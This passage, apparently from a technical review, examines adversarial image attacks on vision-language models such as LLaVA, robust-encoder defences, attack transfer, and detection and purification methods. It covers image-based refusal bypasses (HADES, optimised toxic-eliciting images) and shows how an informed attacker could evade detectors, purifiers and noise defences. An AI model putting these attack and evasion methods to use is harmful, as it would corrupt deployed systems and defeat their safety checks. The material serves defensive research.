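In their second measurement, Mei and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the first visual token's hidden states, the vectors that represent it at each layer of the language model. The states formed separate clusters that spread out gradually from layer 0 to layer 32 for clean images, but were scattered widely for attacked images.

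Mei and colleagues take this as confirmation that an attack on the encoder's output changes the language model's hidden layers. That was certain beforehand, because any change to a network's input, such as using a different photograph, changes its hidden states. The plot would be more informative if it included clean images with random noise, or if it showed that greater scatter went with worse answers. As in VT-Attack's plots, t-SNE also distorts distances between groups, so the scatter doesn't reliably measure damage.

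The choice of the first visual token further limits what the plot can show. In LLaVA's language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This token comes before the other visual tokens and the question, so its hidden states depend only on one patch token and the fixed text at the start of the prompt. They cannot show how the model combines the image with the question.

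### Following the image through the layers

Researchers get better evidence by intervening on the model. In attention knockout, they stop chosen positions from attending to others in some layers by setting the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. If the answer gets worse, it depended on information passing between those positions in those layers.

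Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question from GQA, a set of questions about the contents and layout of photographs, and kept only those that the models answered correctly. They found three stages:

1. In the lower layers, general information about the whole image passes to the question's tokens.
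2. In the middle layers, information about the objects relevant to the question passes to the same tokens.
3. In the higher layers, the combined information passes from the question to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) describes the same route in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that also takes sound and video. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the audio and video tokens in the middle layers greatly reduced performance, while blocking it from the last position had almost no effect.

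Neo and colleagues report a more direct route. In LLaVA-1.5, they stopped the last position from attending to an object's tokens and the tokens next to them. This reduced performance on 100 questions by 18% when done in the middle-to-late layers and by 33% when done in every layer. They conclude that the last position extracts some object information directly. But two-thirds of the performance remained even when they blocked this attention in every layer, so much of the information must have travelled another way. Their results are compatible with a main route through the question and a smaller direct one.

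*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) estimates how much information about the answer is available only from the image tokens and how much only from the text tokens. Across six tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only information declined through the layers, while the text-only information rose sharply near the last layer. This is consistent with visual information moving into the text positions, which is another reason not to treat attention to text as evidence that the image has stopped mattering.

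#### Which layers need the image

Palacios and colleagues tested which layers need the visual tokens. In a chosen range of layers, they left the visual tokens unprocessed and stopped the text from attending to them. They averaged the results over six sets of questions, with 2,000 questions from each.

Doing this in the first six layers preserved more than 90% of the benefit that LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B normally got from the image. Extending it to about half the layers removed nearly all the benefit. Skipping only five layers at a time caused the largest drop for LLaVA around layer 8 of 32 and made no difference near the end.

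By contrast, skipping just a few early layers for text tokens reduced performance on language tasks almost to chance. Palacios and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine pieces of words into concepts, and that visual tokens do not need this step.

Repeating the second stage of LLaVA's training with only layers 6 to 16 of the language model adjustable gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, compared with 93.7% when all the other layers were adjustable instead. Most of what the language model learns about using images can therefore fit into a third of its layers.

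Schaumlöffel and colleagues narrowed the search to individual attention heads. They prepared two versions of each of 50 images, one with an object and one in which an image generator had painted it out. They ran the model on the second version but gave one head the activations it had produced for the first. If P is the perplexity of the correct answer, the head's contribution is

(P without object − P after the transplant) / (P without object − P with object)

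A value of 1 means that transplanting one head's activations brings perplexity all the way back to its level with the object present. If perplexity is 5 without the object, 3 after the transplant and 1 with the object, the value is 0.5. In LLaVA, few heads had a clear effect, and almost all of them were in layers 11 to 16. The transplant is another form of the third control, because it inserts activations from a different image and checks whether the answer changes to match.

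These findings could help locate where in the model an attack causes failures on unrelated questions. A researcher could give LLaVA an attacked image, ask for the capital of France, and block attention from the text tokens to the visual tokens in a few layers at a time. If blocking it in the middle layers restored the answer, the attack would be working through the layers where the model normally uses visual information. If blocking it in the first few layers restored the answer, the attack would be disrupting layers that normally make little use of that information.

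The experiments also help explain why models can do without many of their visual tokens. FastV, a method from *An Image Is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), speeds up a model by discarding half of them after its second layer. This is compatible with the finding that the middle layers depend most on the image, because many tokens share the information those layers need. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced a random 48% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens, the share of objects it named fell by only about three percentage points.

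### Semantic fusion

An attack meant to replace one picture with another can leave the model describing a mixture of the two, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call semantic fusion. In one example, they used TokRA to perturb a photograph of a dog towards a target image of a cat, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph.

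Fusion also occurred in videos. After an attack that replaced a cat video with one about making sauce, the model described a person pouring and scraping a creamy liquid. It also mentioned patterned tiles and a bottle with a red cap, both from the cat video. In another case, the source was a film scene and the target showed someone peeling a potato. The model described someone peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but placed the action outdoors with the woman and the watermark from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appears in neither video.

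These descriptions are fluent, and most of their details come from one or the other of the two sources, which is hard to explain by disruption alone. The language model seems to extract different pieces of content from the altered tokens and combine them into one description.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar go further and say that the language model rationalises contradictory visual signals into a coherent story, but the stone steps can be explained without this. TokRA averages its loss over all positions, so the tokens showing the animal may have moved close to the target while the tokens showing the steps stayed close to the source. The visual tokens would then represent a cat on steps, and the model would be describing them accurately. Comparing each altered token with its source and target versions would show whether this happened.

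It is unknown how often fusion occurs, because Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar asked for detailed descriptions only in selected examples. They did count partial replacements, in which the model confirmed that the target was present but failed to name it as the main object or to deny the source. At 4/255, these made up 42.4% of TokRA's image results and 44.3% of those from their end-to-end attack. Partial replacement is a different measure from fusion, however, and the cat on the steps counted as a complete replacement because the test asked only about the cat and the dog.

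#### Conflicts between an image and text

Models seem to handle a conflict between an image and its accompanying text differently from a conflict that is purely visual. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, citing Deng and colleagues (2025), report that when image and text conflict, one tends to dominate, usually the text. In their own experiments on purely visual conflicts, they find that neither side dominates.

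The comparison is suggestive, but the two conflicts differ. If a caption says that a car is blue and the photograph shows a red one, the model has to choose. A cat and a flight of steps can appear in the same scene, so it can report both. A fairer test would present the same contradiction in both forms. In one, the text would say that the animal is a cat while the picture shows a dog, and in the other, an attack would alter only the tokens covering the dog. If the model followed the text in the first case and blended the animals in the second, the difference would come from how it treats the two kinds of input.

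### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

Both the attacks and the interpretability studies indicate that LLaVA gets most of its information about an object from tokens near the object's position in the image. VEAttack did much more damage through the patch tokens than through the class token, which summarises the whole image. Some patch tokens with unusually large values may also hold summary information. When Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. replaced these with average tokens, LLaVA lost almost none of its ability to identify objects. In Schaumlöffel et al.'s test, the 7B model improved from 58.1% to 59.5%.

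Both approaches also affected yes-or-no answers less than other answers. When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, 51% of LLaVA's correct yes-or-no answers changed, compared with 87% of its correct answers to more specific questions. QAVA did much less harm to InstructBLIP's yes-or-no answers than to its open-ended ones, presumably because yes-or-no answers are easier to guess.

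Successful attacks may spread their damage widely because the visual tokens are redundant. LLaVA can name most objects even when nearly half of its tokens are replaced at random, so an attack that damages only a few may leave enough of the image intact for the model to recognize what it shows. This may be partly why VEAttack works better with a cosine loss, which rewards changing the direction of many tokens, than with a Euclidean loss.

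The usual attack scores could also miss damage to a model's ability to locate objects. In an interpretability study, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens. The share of objects the model named rose from 58.1% to 62.4%, but its success at drawing boxes around them fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. An attack that destroyed only a picture's layout might therefore leave captions almost unchanged while making the model nearly unable to locate objects.

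It is unclear how much of VT-Attack's damage comes from lost information and how much from disruption. The replacement experiments show that LLaVA depends on the content of its visual tokens, and the question about France suggests that attacked tokens can also disrupt the model. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) describes a method that could help to separate the two effects. It gives the language model a single visual token, asks for a description, and records how much probability the model assigns to its most likely first word. A low probability suggests that the token carries little that the model can recognise. Applying the method to the same patch before and after an attack would show whether the model still describes the original object, describes something else or recognises nothing.

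## Robust encoders and other defences

An attack has to change the visual tokens, whether it removes information from them or disrupts the language model that processes them. The main defence is therefore to replace LLaVA's encoder with a robust encoder, trained on perturbed images so that its output changes little under attack. Other defences keep the original encoder and try to clean the image, reject it or round off its tokens.

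Any of these defences can look strong when the test images come from an attacker unaware of the defence. Measuring how much protection remains once attackers adapt requires testing with images optimised with the defence in place.

### How developers train a robust encoder

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a network and correcting it. PGD finds a perturbation that raises the training loss for each image, and the developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, write the goal as

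min over θ: average over images of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, and y is the correct label. The methods differ mainly in the loss L.

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, uses the category labels of ImageNet. It compares the perturbed image's class token with the caption vector of every category and turns the similarities sₖ into probabilities. The loss is high when the correct category y gets a low probability:

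L_TeCoA = −log( exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

This trains the encoder to distinguish ImageNet's categories under attack, but not to preserve anything else, such as the writing on a sign.

FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. It keeps the perturbed image's class token z(x + δ) close to the one that the original CLIP produced for the clean image, z₀(x):

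L_FARE = |z(x + δ) − z₀(x)|²

FARE uses the original CLIP's output as its training target, so the new encoder's output stays similar and a developer can put it into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model. According to Malik and colleagues, FARE trains for only two passes through ImageNet, which preserves CLIP's abilities but limits the gain in robustness.

Sim-CLIP replaces the squared distance with cosine similarity. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, describe an extended version, Sim-CLIP+. If R_c and R_p are the encoder's outputs for the clean and perturbed image, the loss is

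L = −½ [ cos(R_p, fixed R_c) + cos(R_c, fixed R_p) ]

The encoder being trained produces both outputs, so it could reach a perfect score by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent this, each term of the loss treats one output as a constant and adjusts only the other. Unlike FARE's loss, this one does not tie the encoder to the original CLIP, so the encoder's output can drift away from the features LLaVA's projector was trained on.

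TeCoA and FARE both protect the class token, which LLaVA discards. Sim-CLIP appears to do the same, since it compares one overall representation per image. The patch tokens, which LLaVA uses, become more stable only because they share the encoder's layers with the class token. Training against VEAttack's loss, which acts on the patch tokens, would protect them more directly.

Malik and colleagues instead replaced CLIP with one of two larger image classifiers, ViT-H (632 million parameters) or ViT-G (1 billion). LLaVA's usual encoder has 304 million. Other researchers had already trained both classifiers adversarially, first on billions of web images and then on ImageNet. Their training loss was also computed from one classification per image, not from individual patches. Malik and colleagues then repeated LLaVA-1.5's training with each encoder so that the projector and language model could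 adapt to the new tokens.

### Gain and price

Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with three encoders. The attack was informed, since it used each encoder's own gradients, and its budget of 8/255 was twice the 4/255 used in TeCoA and FARE training.

| Encoder | COCO CIDEr, clean | COCO CIDEr, attacked | Share of images under attack at which the defence breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
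| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | – |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 25.3 | 56% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 48.6 | 23% |

The last column gives the share of images that must be attacked before the encoder raises the average score. FARE lowers the score by 13.1 points on clean images and raises it by 44.9 on attacked ones, so its threshold is about 23%. TeCoA's is more than half. A hospital or a moderation service may still accept the lower scores on clean images, because one attacked image can do more harm than many slightly worse captions.

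The table overstates FARE's robustness. Images that Mei and colleagues made on TeCoA's encoder cut FARE's score to 25.1, while images made on FARE itself cut it only to 48.6. The same happened with OpenFlamingo. Images made on another encoder should not lower the score more than images made on the target, so the direct attack must have missed much stronger perturbations within the budget. If 25.1 is taken as the attacked score, FARE breaks even at 38%.

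Malik and colleagues used a stronger test, the end-to-end ensemble attack, on 500 images per dataset. This attacker is also informed and has access to gradients for the entire defended model.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 2.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 18.0 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
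| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-H | 108.4 | 43.9 | 25.1 | 8.2 |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-G | 110.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 10.2 |

The large encoders keep more than twice as much of the caption score as FARE or Sim-CLIP. Retraining LLaVA around a robust encoder does not by itself explain this difference. ViT-B, a smaller encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, scored only 77.3 on clean COCO images after the same retraining. Under a plain APGD attack at 8/255, it scored 29.3, compared with 46.7 for FARE and 75.6 for ViT-G. Encoder size and the amount of adversarial training data evidently matter, though the experiment does not separate their effects.

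The loss of accuracy on clean images is largest for tasks that require reading text. ViT-G lowers TextVQA accuracy by almost 20 points on clean images and raises it by about 10 on attacked ones, so it would improve average accuracy only if more than about two-thirds of the images were attacked.

Robust encoders also perform worse on images with some kinds of bad weather and poor lighting. Malik and colleagues added ordinary distortions to COCO images and measured the share of the caption score lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

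| Loss of caption score (%) | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | Robust-LLaVA, ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 25.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

Fog and low contrast change every pixel by far more than 4/255, in patterns that PGD would not produce, so adversarial training does not prepare the encoder for them. A developer who installs FARE in a car's vision system to stop attackers could therefore make the system much less reliable in fog.

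Targeted attacks are easier to stop. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of APGD on 25 images with three target sentences each. The ordinary model produced the target sentence every time, even at 2/255. At 8/255, the attack's success rate was 12% with FARE, 2.7% with Sim-CLIP and zero with ViT-G. But the defended models still made mistakes. FARE's average caption score in this test fell to 53.9, while ViT-G's stayed near 110.

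#### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

Hossain and Imteaj partly credit Sim-CLIP+ with "obfuscating gradients", which is a warning sign in a defence. If the gradient with respect to the pixels is misleading, PGD stops finding harmful perturbations even though they still exist. Many early defences for image classifiers worked this way and failed when attackers changed methods.

A robustness score is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. In Malik and colleagues' results at 8/255, Sim-CLIP kept a COCO score of 38.1 under plain APGD but only 15.0 under the ensemble. The same change of attack lowered FARE's score from 46.7 to 18.0 and ViT-G's from 75.6 to 47.1.

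#### Two encoders are as weak as the weaker one

Some models use the tokens of two encoders side by side. Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA with both ViT-G and ordinary CLIP. It scored 125.9 on clean COCO images, almost the same as CLIP alone, but it lost most of ViT-G's robustness. Under APGD at 4/255, its score fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G alone and 12.4 for CLIP alone.

The robust tokens were still in the sequence, but the language model had learned to rely on CLIP's better tokens and kept relying on them even when an attack corrupted them. Pairing ViT-G with FARE gave 64.8, close to the 61.1 for FARE alone.

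### Refusal failures and toxic replies

An encoder that resists small perturbations should make it harder to weaken a model's refusals with an optimised image. Malik and colleagues ran two tests of harmful output. In the first, a safety classifier judged replies to 600 requests made with HADES, an attack that writes the harmful part of a request into the image as text and adds a generated harmful picture. In the second, they optimised an image with the method of Qi and colleagues and paired it with about 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

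| Encoder | HADES success (%) | Toxic replies, 16/255 (%) | 64/255 (%) | 128/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.4 | 48 | 42 | 45 |
| FARE | 55.9 | 23 | 25 | 52 |
| Sim-CLIP | 55.8 | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-H | 45.4 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-G | 48.1 | 12 | 11 | 19 |

All the robust encoders reduced toxic replies at a perturbation budget of 16/255. At 128/255, 32 times the training budget, FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP. The main text of *Robust-LLaVA* labels the 64/255 results as 128/255, so this reversal is not visible there, but the appendix lists all three budgets.

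The optimisation was also uneven. The attack on ordinary CLIP did best at the smallest budget, even though a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

Neither test reports how the models behave with an unaltered image. LLaVA often complies with harmful requests even without an attack, so the rates above are useful for comparing encoders but do not show how much of each rate is due to the attack.

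This version of HADES adds no small perturbation, so resistance to such perturbations cannot explain its lower success rate against robust encoders. The attack may fail more often because these encoders are worse at reading text, and a model cannot carry out a request it cannot read. Sim-CLIP fits this explanation poorly, since it reads text about as badly as the large encoders but resists HADES less. Testing the models with the same requests typed into the prompt would show whether they had become safer or only worse at reading text in images.

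### Images made on a robust encoder transfer better

Publishing a robust encoder also gives attackers a new substitute model. Mei and colleagues used each of the three encoders to make adversarial images, then tested them on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the other two, again with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Images made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
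| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Adversarial images made using CLIP have almost no effect on the robust versions. The small rise in TeCoA's score is probably a sampling effect. Adversarial images made using FARE, however, cut ordinary CLIP's score to 38.7, and those made using TeCoA cut it to 22.1.

Adversarial images made on FARE also transfer better than those made on CLIP to models with other encoders. At 16/255, images made on FARE lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, while images made on CLIP lowered it only to 55.2. The effect also appears in image search, which matches pictures with captions. Another model, ALBEF, failed to rank a correct caption first for 17% of pictures when Mei and colleagues used CLIP as the source, and for 35% when they used FARE.

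Mei and colleagues call this a Möbius band, because encoders that defend better can also be used to build better attacks. They explain that ordinary CLIP reacts to faint, fine-grained noise that does not affect other networks. A robust encoder ignores such noise, so PGD has to find changes that alter the picture's meaning for almost any encoder.

To support this, they tracked how far the patch tokens moved during the attack. FARE's tokens hardly moved when the attack images were made on CLIP, which fits the explanation well. CLIP's tokens moved most when the images were made on FARE, which is puzzling because images made on CLIP did far more damage, leaving a score of 3.7 compared with 38.7 for those made on FARE. The distance the tokens moved is a poor guide to damage here, as it was for VEAttack's Euclidean version.

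Malik and colleagues found a clearer exception. ViT-G is more robust than FARE, so images made on it should transfer even better if robustness is the cause, but they transferred worse. With the end-to-end ensemble at 8/255, images made on ViT-G left ordinary CLIP at 113.8 out of 126.5, while images made on FARE left it at 44.9. FARE is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP and ViT-G is not, so robustness seems to help an image transfer mainly between related encoders. MiniGPT-4's encoder may also count as related to CLIP, because its developers trained it partly to reproduce CLIP's features.

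### Models with separately trained encoders

Using an encoder that differs from CLIP might then be a defence in itself. Mei and colleagues made adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, which those models' developers had trained further or separately, and tested the images on other models.

| COCO CIDEr | Clean | Images made on mPLUG-Owl2 | Images made on Qwen-VL |
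|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 9.1 | 128.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.8 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 115.5 | 114.5 | 119.4 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 79.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

Each attack severely degrades the model it was made for but has little effect on the others. VT-Attack shows the same pattern. Mei and colleagues suggest that large models develop specialised features, citing a t-SNE plot in which the encoders' tokens form separate clusters. The plot is weak evidence, because tokens from two encoders whose outputs differ only by a rotation would also form separate clusters, even though the encoders would share every weakness.

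If a company trains its own encoder and keeps the weights secret, an attacker can no longer download an exact copy of it. Publishing the weights removes that advantage, as the scores of 9.1 and 19.3 show. Secrecy still gives only partial protection. Images made on FARE at 16/255 lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score to 88.0 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4, drops several times larger than those caused by images made on CLIP.

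Li, Yang and colleagues introduced a more effective attack, designed for transfer, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. MABA is an untargeted black-box attack that uses only CLIP ViT-L/14 and the image's caption. It passes the image and caption vectors through a learned projection meant to imitate an unknown model's projector, then pushes the image's vector away from the caption's. It also weakens the strongest patterns of variation among the patch tokens in CLIP's middle layers. None of the main victim models used the same encoder.

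With a budget of 16/255, MABA cut the caption score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 80.5 to 26.9, GPT-5 from 84.5 to 42.1, Claude 4.5 from 81.3 to 44.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 85.0 to 39.1. GPT-4o scored the captions on their similarity to human captions, with 100 as a perfect match. The near absence of transfer in Mei and colleagues' test is therefore due to attacks that were not designed to transfer, as well as to differences between encoders.

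Li and colleagues also looked for features that make a model harder to attack. Enlarging the language model hardly helped. Models did better when they had a larger image encoder, or when their developers had trained the encoder along with the projector. Li and colleagues interpreted this as greater robustness, but they made all their adversarial images using ordinary CLIP. Both features make an encoder less like CLIP, so the images may simply have transferred less well. Attacking each model with its own gradients would settle the question.

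The same limit applies to their test of defended models.

| Caption score | Clean | MABA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, no defence | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE's encoder (Robust-CLIP) | 68.5 | 62.6 |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-G | 68.6 | 66.9 |

The defended models lose only two to six points, but the attacker did not know about the defence. With access to the defence's gradients, the ensemble attack cut ViT-G's COCO score by more than half at half this budget. The defence does not account for all of the 13-point gap on clean images, because LLaVA-OneVision is a newer and stronger model than LLaVA-1.5, which Malik and colleagues built on.

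### Adding noise or changing the prompt

The defence that takes the least compute is adding random noise to every image, which may break up the attacker's pattern. Wang and colleagues tried this on BLIP-2 with images from VT-Attack.

| Size of added noise | CLIP score, clean images | CLIP score, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.44 | 20.32 |
| 4/255 | 30.38 | 20.48 |
| 6/255 | 30.21 | 21.12 |
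| 8/255 | 30.29 | 22.67 |

Adding random noise as large as the attack's perturbation budget recovers less than a quarter of the lost score. Random noise has no preferred direction, so it cancels little of a pattern that PGD has coordinated across the whole image. The clean score hardly falls, so a defender could add more noise, and recovery was growing faster as the noise reached 8/255.

The defence does poorly even against these images, which came from an attacker who did not expect noise. An informed attacker would add fresh random noise at each PGD step and average the gradient over several draws, which favours perturbations that survive the noise.

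Changing the text prompt is also an easy defence. Malik and colleagues tried putting a warning of a possible or certain attack before the caption request, or adding random characters or a random sentence instead. At 4/255, the best of these changes raised the ordinary model's score from 3.0 to 5.3, still too low to be useful. ViT-G's score rose from 76.8 to 87.7.

The random sentence helped both models more than either warning did, so the content of the warnings probably doesn't explain the improvement. The added text more likely helped because the end-to-end attack had tuned its images to a different prompt. An informed attacker could optimise over many prompts, as CroPA does. A new prompt would not repair LLaVA's visual tokens after an attack on the encoder.

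### Purification, detection and discrete tokens

Purification tries to restore the image before it reaches the encoder. A typical purifier adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then reconstructs a clean image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. BLIP-2's results suggest that the noise has to be well above 8/255. The more noise the purifier adds, the more detail it has to invent, which is a particular risk for small print and medical scans.

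In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues use a diffusion model as a purifier that only has to turn the perturbation into something like ordinary random noise, and they fine-tune the vision-language model to tolerate such noise. An attacker who knows about the defence would run the purifier inside the optimisation and average over its random draws. Each step would take more computation, but the attacker could still compute a gradient.

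Detection methods try to identify and reject attacked images without modifying them. Hossain and Imteaj describe two detectors aimed at refusal failures. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input to expose an attack. This adds computation to every query, and the method depends on the model's own safety training. CIDER compares the image with the text to find perturbed images, but it lowers the model's performance on ordinary inputs. VT-Attack needs only harmless questions, so a detector that relies on refusals has little evidence for detecting it.

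Li and colleagues describe a possible sign of attack that does not depend on the request. They took the patch tokens in an encoder's last block, subtracted the average token and computed the singular values of what remained. These values measure how strongly the tokens vary along each of a set of independent patterns. All four attacks they tested, on four different encoders, shrank the ten largest values relative to the next forty. They propose using such regularities to detect attacks.

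MABA itself shows how an informed attacker could respond, because its loss already includes a term that controls these singular values. Reversing the term's purpose would keep them near their clean levels. In general, if D(x + δ) is a detector's suspicion score and λ sets its weight, the attacker maximises

L_attack(x + δ) − λ · D(x + δ)

The detector then helps only if evading it leaves too little of the budget for the attack to succeed. TokRA and FATA are also harder to detect by looking for abnormal tokens, because TokRA moves the tokens towards those of a real photograph and FATA keeps them close to their original directions.

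Discretisation rounds each visual token to the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Suppose each token is a single number and the codebook contains only 0 and 1. An attack that moves a token from 0.1 to 0.3 has no effect, because both round to 0, but a move to 0.6 turns it into 1. Rounding therefore removes small changes but enlarges those that cross the boundary between two entries. VT-Attack and VEAttack move tokens a long way, so many tokens would probably cross a boundary. A coarser codebook has fewer boundaries but loses more of the picture.

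Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop an end-to-end attack that relied on that gradient. This is the hidden-gradient problem again, and an unmodified encoder attack avoids it by computing its loss before the rounding. A fair test of discrete tokens would attack the encoder's continuous output first, then use the distances to the codebook entries to push each token across its nearest boundary.
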